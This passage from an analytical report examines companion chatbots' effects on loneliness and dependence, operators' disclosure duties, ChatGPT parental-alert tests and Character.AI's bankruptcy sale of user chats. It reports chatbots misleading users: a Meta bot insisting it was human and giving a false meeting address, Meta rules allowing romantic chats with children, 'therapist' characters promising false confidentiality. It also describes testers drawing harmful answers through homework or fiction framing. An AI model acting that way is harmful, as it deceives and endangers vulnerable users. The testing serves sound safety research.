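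The participants also knew what the researchers had asked them to do. A person who spends a month telling a chatbot about their private life may become more aware of being lonely, or may guess what the study is about. This is less likely to explain the extra dinners alone, since people can count those. To protect privacy, the researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check which kinds of conversation did harm. The instruction also combined talking to an AI with dwelling on personal matters every day, and the dwelling might lower some people's mood even if they wrote in a diary instead.

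UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller Canadian trial in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a student they did not know, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, but the university did not report that it did worse. New students may benefit more than most people from texting a classmate, who could become a friend they see on campus.

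*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people either used an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming. Going back to an app every day is therefore weak evidence of emotional dependence.

In all these trials, researchers told people to talk to a chatbot, whereas real users choose to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found an advantage for AI support only when people had chosen it, though support they had not chosen also changed their preferences. Trials that assign chatbots to the general public may therefore underestimate the benefit to people who seek one out. They may also underestimate the harm, if people prone to dependence are more likely to seek one out.

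### Relief from loneliness and suicidal thoughts

Other experiments have found that companion chatbots relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024, published in the Journal of Consumer Research in 2026), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues first examined reviews of companion apps and found that users often associated them with feeling less lonely. They then found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than the other activities they tested. In a further study, loneliness also fell over a week of use, and feeling heard seemed to account for much of the relief.

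These results can be consistent with the French ones, because a person may feel better after every conversation and still be lonelier after a month if the conversations have replaced evenings with friends. The UK trial found part of this pattern. The friendly chatbot improved people's mood just after they talked to it, but the improvement shrank over the month and their general emotional health did not change. The effect may also depend on what the chatbot replaces, since someone who rarely has visitors has fewer evenings with friends to lose. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and reported less loneliness.

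The most serious benefit that users have reported is help with suicidal thoughts. In a study published in 2024, Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that 90% of the students surveyed counted as lonely, a far higher share than in comparable student populations.

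People can judge well whether a conversation helped them through a bad night, and these 30 accounts deserve to be taken as seriously as 30 accounts of harm. They also share the same weakness, because nobody can observe what these students would have done without Replika. The survey could not reach users who had died, and it would tend to miss those who had quit because the app made them feel worse. It therefore cannot show whether Replika prevented more suicidal crises than it aggravated. But it does give regulators and operators a reason to consider who might lose help when they restrict or close such a service.

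### What users tell researchers and what they share

Most participants in these trials were not regular users of companion apps. Surveys and donated chats cover regular users, but only those who agree to take part.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users and found that those who used the app more intensively reported higher well-being on average. But the 12% who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported well-being about half a standard deviation lower than the rest. The gap was wider among those who used the app intensively or told it more about themselves.

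People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were more likely to use the app mainly for companionship, which suggests that some of these users were unhappy to begin with. The difference was small, though. A person whose social circle was one standard deviation smaller was about three percentage points more likely to give companionship as the main reason. The researchers also looked for signs that companionship from the app made up for having few friends and found none, but a single survey can't show what would have happened to these users without the app.

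Average effects may be so small partly because chatbots help some users and harm others. For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), a small social network and problematic use of the chatbot predicted loneliness better than time spent with it. Time spent did not predict loneliness directly, and longer sessions were related to it mainly through problematic use, so two people could spend the same time in an app and fare very differently.

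Liu and colleagues sorted the users into seven profiles by statistically grouping those with similar answers. Some had become more confident with other people, while others were at risk of greater isolation. The profiles are useful for describing users, but they are not naturally distinct types, since the researchers chose seven groups partly because that number was easy to interpret.

Chat logs can show behaviour that people would not report in a survey. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses chats that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier project. It distinguishes emotional reliance, turning to a chatbot for comfort, which can be harmless, from overreliance, which is compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's own judgement. It treats harm separately because a person can show signs of overreliance without visible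 damage.

Five people read 114 conversations that were not purely role play. They found at least one behaviour related to overreliance in 72 of them (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. They saw harm in 12 conversations (10.5%). No single behaviour reliably accompanied harm. Combinations mattered more, such as when a user was distressed, deferred to the chatbot's judgement and had nobody else to ask.

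These percentages are based on only 110 people. The earlier project had surveyed 303 users, of whom 167 agreed to donate chats, and Nguyen and colleagues had 110 left after exclusions. Half of the 63 donors whose files had usable dates had chat histories covering less than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show dependence developing. The readers could recognise harm only if it appeared in the chat, so they would have missed a user who lost a friend and never mentioned it.

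The team also tested whether software could do the readers' work. Freely available language models recognised 12 of the 14 behaviours satisfactorily in at least one set-up. Outsiders can therefore build tools to detect overreliance, but they have few conversations to analyse.

### Counting a rare harm

A chatbot's operator has all of its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. The company was looking for attachment that came at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.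 The number over a year would be higher if different people showed the signs in different weeks.

A university team that randomly sampled 1,000 ChatGPT users should expect to find one or two such people (1,000 × 0.0015 = 1.5), and would have a 22% chance of finding none. To find 100, it would need a sample of about 67,000, more than 30 times the size of the UK trial. Even a sample as large as the French trial would contain only about 19.

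Finding out what causes the problem takes far more people. If a new version of the chatbot raised the share from 0.15% to 0.18%, that would add 240,000 people among 800 million users. An experiment would need about 290,000 users of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. No university could afford to recruit so many, but the two groups together would be less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI could run the comparison with people who agreed to take part. It could also compare the figures before and after an update, though other things might change at the same time.

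Outsiders also can't tell how accurate the 0.15% figure is, because it depends on OpenAI's classifier, and a classifier can miss people who are very attached and flag people who are not. When a condition is rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms matters, because there are so many unaffected people to flag by mistake. The table shows two invented classifiers that would both flag about 0.15% of 800 million users.

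| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of very attached users it detects | 80% | 30% |
| Share of other users it flags by mistake | 0.1% | 0% |
| Users it flags | About 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Users who are really very attached | 480,000 | 4 million |

With classifier A, two-thirds of the flagged users would be false alarms. Classifier B would make no false flags but would miss most of the people affected. The published figure would be the same, but the true number could be eight times as high in one case as in the other.

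To find out which case is closer to the truth, independent reviewers would need to read a random sample of the flagged conversations, and a much larger sample of the rest to look for people the classifier missed. Only OpenAI can supply those conversations, and it has good privacy reasons to restrict access to them. Reviewers might also disagree about what they read. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge the chatbot's replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

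OpenAI acknowledged that its estimates might change materially and that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its announcement gave no error rates. It had published the instructions for the classifiers used in its earlier study, so other researchers can run those classifiers on donated chats, though not on ChatGPT's traffic.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. It did not report whether users became less attached, slept better or saw more of their friends.

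## Attempts to make operators disclose what they know

OpenAI chose which figures about its most attached users to publish. Journalists, state officials and lawmakers have tried to obtain information that operators did not volunteer. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal rules that Meta had written for its chatbots.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters report, the standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to call a child attractive, and listed a compliment on a shirtless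 eight-year-old's body as an acceptable example. They did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibited content that sexualised children. Stone also acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Their approval makes it harder to call the passages a mistake, although some of them may not have read every example in the 200 pages.

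These rules could affect what a child read. If a contractor checking replies for use in training found one in which a character flirted with a 13-year-old, the standards allowed the contractor to approve it, and the model could learn to write similar replies. The teenager would see the reply but not the standards behind it. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers, but readers could not tell from the chats alone whether the software was breaking its rules or following them. The document showed that the rules had permitted some of this behaviour, though not how often it happened. It also stated that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

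Users could not read Meta's standards. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found this confidentiality understandable but frustrating, because such documents are among the best guides to how a chatbot can be expected to behave. Senator Ed Markey noted that the standards repeatedly used children in examples, even though Meta supposedly barred them from its platforms. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised version, so outsiders had to rely on the company's account of what it had removed.

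### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Reuters also reported that month on the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been talking to one of Meta's chatbots. The leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) summarised the case in a letter to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. A stroke years earlier had reduced Wongbandue's ability to focus and forced him to retire. In their last exchanges, the chatbot repeatedly assured him that it was a real person and gave him a false address where they could meet. He suffered fatal injuries on the way there.

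Wongbandue was travelling to meet someone who did not exist, so it is easier to see how the chatbot's replies affected his actions than in the suicide cases, although the chatbot did not directly cause his injuries. The committee's short account does not establish whether Meta's standards allowed a character to claim to be human.

### The letter from 44 attorneys general

On 25 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories wrote to 12 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Character Technologies, Chai and Luka. They argued that the companies' "immediate access to data about user interactions" made them the first line of defence for children, and warned that a company that knowingly harmed children would answer for it (National Association of Attorneys General [NAAG], 2025).

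The letter did not demand any documents or set a deadline. It also seems to rely only on press reports for its account of Meta's rules. Its objection to chatbots that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" uses Reuters' summary of the standards, not a passage that Reuters quoted from them.

### The FTC's orders to seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide information, but not Luka or Chai. It issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. Unlike the Italian case against Luka, the orders were not accusations of wrongdoing.

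The companies still had to respond. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC can go to federal court if a company fails to comply, and a company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel its order. The FTC does not use the answers themselves for law enforcement, but what it learns can influence later cases.

The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer 23 numbered items and required a company official to swear to the answers. Most items covered the period from January 2022. The table lists the main demands.

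| Subject | What the company had to provide |
|---|---|
| Making money from engagement | Every way it earned money from the chatbot, monthly revenue by age group, and any connection it had drawn between revenue and how much people used the product |
| Keeping people talking | Plans and features meant to make chats longer or more frequent, and features likely to have that effect |
| Time spent | Minutes per chat, per day and per month for the middle user and for heavy users, by age group |
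| Testing for harm | Checks before and after release, the safeguards it considered, and its reasons for rejecting any of them |
| Research | Studies of possible harm or of effects on engagement, including A/B tests |
| Complaints and warnings | Users' complaints with identifying details removed, and documents about concerns raised by employees |
| Use of chats | What it collected and inferred, how long it kept the data, who could see it, and who received or bought it |
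| Sexual content | How it decided what to allow, and how those decisions affected what minors received |

The FTC asked for the 95th percentile of time spent, the point that only the most active 5% of users exceed. This could show heavy use that an average would hide. Chai's researchers had left out conversations of more than 100 messages. If the median user spent 10 minutes a day in an app and the 95th percentile was four hours, the FTC would know that one user in 20 spent at least four hours a day there.

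The order also covered all internal rules on what chatbots may produce, which included Meta's standards. FTC Commissioner Melissa Holyoak was concerned by reports that employees might have warned their companies about inadequate protection for young users (The Washington Times, 2025). The demand for documents about employees' concerns could help the FTC check those reports.

Though broad, the order put everyone aged 25 or over in one group, so the answers would not separate a 76-year-old stroke survivor from a 30-year-old. In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate Special Committee on Aging asked the FTC to look specifically at older adults and people with disabilities. They acknowledged that AI might also benefit older people, for example by helping them live independently.

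The public will also see much less than the FTC does. The agency said it would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. It might report that some companies had found that a feature made users lonelier, but without naming the companies, users could not tell whether the operator of their own chatbot was among them.

A study of this kind usually ends in a staff report, often with recommendations, according to DLA Piper. The FTC's report was still forthcoming in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Miller and Swift that lawmakers needed empirical evidence to settle debates that revolved around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. The report does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, nearly 15 months after the orders.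 The FTC also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), but those subpoenas are separate from the companion study.

### California's SB 243

California and New York have passed laws that require operators to disclose some things continuously, even when no one is investigating them. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers chatbots that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. The law defines chatbots by what they can do, not by how their makers advertise them, so it may also cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

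Since 1 January 2026 the law has required an operator to tell users clearly that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them this in every case and remind them to take a break at least every three hours of continuous use. Every operator must also have a procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users to a crisis service, and must publish the details on its website.

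From 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they showed users in the previous calendar year, and describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data, which must not include personal information.

These counts will be hard to interpret. Suppose two apps each have a million users, and one reports 20,000 referrals while the other reports 2,000. The first app may have more users in distress, be better at detecting them, or be showing the notice to people who are writing a sad story. The reports count notices, not people, so one teenager who received 55 notices would add 55 to the total. Operators do not have to report what the chatbot wrote after a notice.

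The law also lets anyone harmed by a violation sue for a court order and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026) notes in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that they can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. A lawsuit that reaches discovery could reveal far more than the annual report does, including engagement figures and test results, though the public may never see them, as in the Garcia case.

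### New York's companion law

New York's law, passed in May 2025 and in force since that November, covers AI designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship. It describes these systems as remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts customer service and workplace tools.

Operators must tell every user, including adults, that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Operators must also make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Operators do not have to send the state regular reports.

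A notice like this might have helped Wongbandue, but he would have had to believe it over the character's repeated claims to be real. The later reminders will reach few people. Chai reported an average session of 90 minutes, so most of its users would probably leave before the first one at three hours.

### What each measure exposes

The next table compares the two state laws with the FTC's order. The FTC receives its answers confidentially, while most disclosures the state laws require go to users or the public.

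| Hidden fact | FTC order | SB 243 | New York's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the character is human | Asks what the company tells users | Users must learn this if they might be misled, and known minors always | Every user must learn this |
| How the operator handles suicidal messages | Yes | Yes, published | Operators need a procedure but need not publish it |
| How many crisis referrals users receive | Asks for records of harmful replies and of the action taken | Yes, from 2027 | No |
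| How the operator uses or sells chats | Yes | No | No |
| Engagement figures | Yes | No | No |
| A/B test results | Yes | No | No |
| When the model changed | Yes | No | No |
| Why the operator removes a character | Yes | No | No |

Neither state law would have required Luka to tell Replika's users in February 2023 that it had added a filter, or required Chai's operator to tell users that the app chose replies by predicting whether they would keep writing. The laws mostly deal with mistaken beliefs about the software and with suicide. Unless someone sues or investigates, operators keep to themselves the information that could show how their business models affect users.

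Mills lists Connecticut's SB 5 among the later laws that restrict companion platforms. The European Union's AI Act also requires that people be told when they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious.

### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Some disclosures go only to the user's family. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive a warning if the software detects signs that the teenager may be in danger. A small team of trained reviewers decides whether to send the warning, and the parent does not see the conversation.

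The Center for Countering Digital Harm, known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, tested these alerts in October 2026. Brinsa describes the test in detail in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The researchers created four accounts for fictional 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. They linked each to a parent account, waited at least a day, and then asked the same 30 questions on each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm.

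The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts received none, although the researchers checked for at least five days after the test. None of the four accounts received a warning about eating disorders, even though the researchers judged half of ChatGPT's first answers on that subject harmful.

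The researchers also tested the chatbot's answers and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71, often claiming that the question was for homework or fiction, and got harmful answers in 49 of those, for a total of 98 of 120 (82%). These figures measure how well the safeguards held up against difficult questions and a persistent user, not how often an ordinary teenager gets a harmful answer.

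OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the Center did not apply its method consistently across AI products. Such inconsistency would not explain why two parents heard nothing, though it would be a good reason not to rank ChatGPT against its competitors.

*OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives the Center's summary that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That may be a count of conversations, since the test produced only three alerts. But a parent needs only one warning to check on a child, so the number of accounts that received none is more useful. With only four accounts, though, that number is very imprecise. If two fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The Center also has a stake, because its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI.

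A separate test also suggests that the alerts are unreliable. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports no alerts on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts, although testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. Alerts came only on accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. Tech Times UK reported two alerts across 450 prompts (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

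OpenAI replied that most of this testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The Center's results partly fit that explanation. Two of its accounts triggered alerts after at least a day's wait, which also shows that an account doesn't always need weeks of history to trigger one. But the other two accounts had the same minimum wait and triggered nothing. OpenAI's records could show whether the software missed those conversations or a reviewer decided they did not justify a warning. The Institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

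The Institute also found that when testers registered as adults and later told ChatGPT that they were 13, the chatbot acknowledged this, but their accounts never switched to the teenage version. The protections for minors in laws such as SB 243 apply when the operator knows a user's age, so a court might have to decide whether a company knows a user's age when the user has told only its chatbot.

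OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT the same month (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*).

### Objections to disclosure rules

Privacy is a serious objection to disclosure, because the most informative records are also the most intimate. A referral count reveals nothing about any one user, but it explains little. Full conversations would explain much more, but they could identify people even with their names removed. Alerts to parents also reduce teenagers' privacy somewhat.

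Rules that protect only minors create another privacy problem, because the operator has to find out who is a minor. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes age checks for all users because they force companies to collect more personal information. It proposes instead that parents be able to mark a device as a child's, and that apps with age-restricted content be required to check for that signal. This would need less data than checking everyone's identity documents, but it would not protect a child who borrowed an adult's phone or whose parents never turned the setting on.

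Ambrose also objects to the cost of complying with many different rules. By August 2026, US states had introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots. Meta can more easily employ lawyers to follow them all than Chai, which has about 15 staff, so differing state laws might favour the largest companies. A single federal standard would reduce that burden. The cost also depends on what a law requires. Answering all 23 items in the FTC's order would take many hours of work, though the agency invited companies to discuss narrowing it. Publishing engagement figures would take much less work, because operators already calculate them for their own tests.

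Ambrose, writing for ITIF, recommends transparency, along with parental controls, more research and measures for conversations in which children express suicidal thoughts. But Ambrose warns against moral panic and the "addiction" narrative, and against relying on warning labels to teach people about harm. The small or unclear average effects in the trials give this caution some support.

Weak evidence is a better argument against banning companion chatbots than against making operators disclose what they know. If companion chatbots help people, a ban could take that help away. Disclosure could show whether they do. Ferguson made a similar argument for the FTC study.

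Disclosure rules could also discourage research. If a company must hand over any study that finds harm, its lawyers may advise it not to look for harm, so that it has nothing to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring operators to measure particular outcomes. SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal thoughts with evidence-based methods, but neither state law requires them to measure loneliness, lost sleep or emotional dependence.

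## The sale of Character.AI's stored chats in 2026

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it sells assets or works out how to pay its debts. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company attributed the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", and the family lawsuits had hastened its decline. A bankruptcy court in Delaware then had to consider what an operator may do with its stored chats, a question the companion laws in California and New York do not address.

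Character.AI was still a large service, with 12 million monthly users worldwide who spent an average of two hours a day in the app, according to a Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

### A licence for Disney and a package with the chats

Before the filing, the company had struggled to find a buyer. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's banker thought lawsuits and regulators had deterred bidders. The company then offered its assets in two parts.

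Disney bid $20 million for a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology. The licence did not cover the app or its users' data. If nobody had bought the rest, Character.AI would have closed.

The rest was a package containing the app, the brand, the AI models, and users' accounts and chats. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the package also included the company's accounts with advertising networks. On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the package's "stalking horse", the bidder whose early offer sets a minimum price for an auction. Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take over some of the company's liabilities.

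Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day, which is not suspicious in itself because investors often set up a new company for a single purchase. But the contract named no parent company or investors, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the financial backer secret. Hong reports that Character.AI argued disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid in the week before the auction on condition that the company identify the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Without that condition, users might not have learned who was behind the proposed new owner of their chats.

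### Why reports give two prices

On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company valued the bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) gives only the cash portion, $24.7 million. *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the remaining $7 million or more was not cash. The company did not itemise the non-cash portion in its announcement, but it may include liabilities that the buyer would take over, as the opening bid did.

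Disney won the licence for $20 million. A third company, Immersive Holdings, would have the right to buy the platform if Smirks and Pangs did not complete the purchase. Both sales needed the judge's approval at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December. He had not ruled by 6 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

The larger figure is about $1.50 for each of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts. The chats alone are worth less than that to the buyer, because the price also covers the app, the brand and the models.

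### What users had heard about privacy

One of the "therapist" characters that promised Hengesbach and Winters confidentiality began its reply with "Your privacy is my top priority". *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts that state attorneys general quoted this reply to the bankruptcy court. The Justice Department's filing quotes another character's answer to a user who asked whether conversations were private: "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay."

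The company's privacy policy stated that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But it also said the company might disclose personal information, and it allowed the company to transfer that information if the business was sold. The Justice Department called the policy "ambiguous".

The company could argue that these statements are consistent, because selling a list of users to an advertiser differs from transferring a whole service to a new owner. But a teenager who had just read a promise of confidentiality from a "therapist" had little reason to look for that distinction.

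Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, had found similar privacy problems in February 2024, when it reviewed 11 romantic chatbots, including Replika and Chai but not Character.AI. It gave all of them its privacy warning label. Ten might share or sell personal data, or had policies too vague to rule it out. Only about half gave every user the right to delete their data. The review relied heavily on what the companies had published, so it shows what their policies allowed more reliably than how they handled data in practice.

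Some things have improved since then. Italy's data protection authority fined Luka in 2025, partly because Replika's privacy policy was unclear. When Character.AI went bankrupt, its users could delete their accounts or export their data. But the vague wording that Mozilla criticised was still a problem in October 2026, when the Justice Department could not tell from Character.AI's policy exactly what the company was allowed to sell.

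### Whether a sale clause counts as consent

Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Under US bankruptcy law, if the policy in force on the day a company files forbids giving personal data to outsiders, the company can sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a judge approves it after an independent ombudsman has had the chance to advise the court. The judge must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

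Character.AI had updated its policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer. The Justice Department wanted the company to show whether earlier versions had mentioned transfers in a sale, how it had told users about changes, and whether it had given them enough notice. If the sale clause was new in July, people who had stopped using the app before then had never agreed to it. The company has a stronger case if the clause had been there for years.

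There are good reasons to allow such clauses. Without them, customers might lose their histories whenever a business changed owners. Companion chatbots also need old conversations to imitate memory, so users who want to keep the same character benefit if the new owner receives the chats. And creditors would recover less if the company could sell only the app without the chats.

But agreeing to a policy at sign-up is weak evidence that someone accepts a particular sale years later. Sydney Saubestre, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before their data goes to a buyer. She also warned that detailed chats can identify people even after a company removes their names. Consent is even more doubtful for children, and the lawyer Madeline Pendley told Giella that "no child can meaningfully consent to this."

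Many people ignore emails from apps they no longer use, so if users had to opt in, the buyer would probably receive far fewer accounts and pay less. But for people who had forgotten what they once told a chatbot, leaving their chats out of the sale would be better than giving them to strangers.

### The privacy ombudsman

A consumer privacy ombudsman is an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on how a sale would affect customers' personal data. The ombudsman can examine the privacy policy, what customers could lose or gain, and whether there are less harmful ways to carry out the sale. The judge does not have to follow the advice.

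On 27 October the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman, as did many states. At a hearing three days later the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. He later ordered the appointment. The ombudsman's task was to review any proposed sale that involved accounts, chats, sensitive personal information or AI-related assets, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, a press release from Oregon's Department of Justice (Nguyen, 2026).

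The US Trustee named Lucy Thomson, a data privacy expert, on 18 November, 13 days before the auction and 19 days before the hearing. She and the US Trustee objected to Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder but withdrew their objections once the company identified its backer, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Giella cites. Withdrawing her objection did not mean she approved of the sale itself.

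### The contract and the states' objection

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's standard contract for bidders contained none of them.

The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November did more to address privacy, but mainly to protect the buyer. Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and its dealings with regulators, but these would lapse when the sale closed. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the buyer made no commitments about privacy or safety after that point. The contract also required a court order that let the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties"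 and freed the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the app.

A buyer understandably wants protection from lawsuits over past conversations, because nobody would pay much for a company that could face an unlimited number of them. But someone who later discovered a harmful chat from 2024 would have to seek compensation from what was left of a bankrupt company.

On 24 November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, announced that they had objected to the sale. They said the sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul's summary of the objection, the sale terms did not require the buyer to keep the company's existing privacy promises or to delete data when users asked, and the buyer could pass the data on without telling users. Raoul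 also noted that federal law prohibits companies from sharing personal information about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

The states also objected because Character.AI had given bidders information about its safety failures and legal risks that it had not given the judge, the states or the users. Potential investors need such information to decide on a price, but users could also have used it to decide whether to stay on the service.

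On 2 December the company denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. It said user information was moving with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that Smirks and Pangs would not receive the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them. The table compares the states' main requests with the position after the auction.

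| What the states asked for | Position after the auction |
|---|---|
| Reject Smirks and Pangs as the opening bidder | The judge approved it after the company named its backer, and it won the auction. |
| Deny it a $350,000 fee if someone else bought the platform | The fee mattered less once Smirks and Pangs had won. |
| Leave out children's chats | The company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. |
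| Leave out other sensitive data | The company announced no such exclusion for adults. |
| Leave out models trained on sensitive data | The AI models are part of the sale. |
| Impose conditions that protect users | The company says the buyer is "committed" to high standards. A binding condition would have to come from the contract or the judge. |

The exclusion of minors is a substantial concession if the company can carry it out accurately. But some children gave a false age when they signed up, and the company would have to identify them by other means. Others have since turned 18, and the states had argued that the law protects chats people wrote as minors even if they are adults now. The 2.1 million figure matches the company's count from March 2025. If those users' ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about a third would have turned 18 by the time of the sale. The announcement does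 not explain whether their old chats would be excluded from the sale, or whether the company would delete the data it excluded.

The platform could also change hands without many of the people who ran its safety systems. Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's workforce, according to Harrison Dupré. The only employee the November contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire was the company's top lawyer, though Smirks and Pangs can recruit others.

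### What users could do

Users could delete their accounts or download their data before the sale closed. Downloading gave them a copy but left the company's copy in place. Deletion was the stronger protection, but someone who had spent two years talking to a companion would have to give it up to keep a new owner from getting the chats. Replika's users had already shown how painful it can be to lose a companion.

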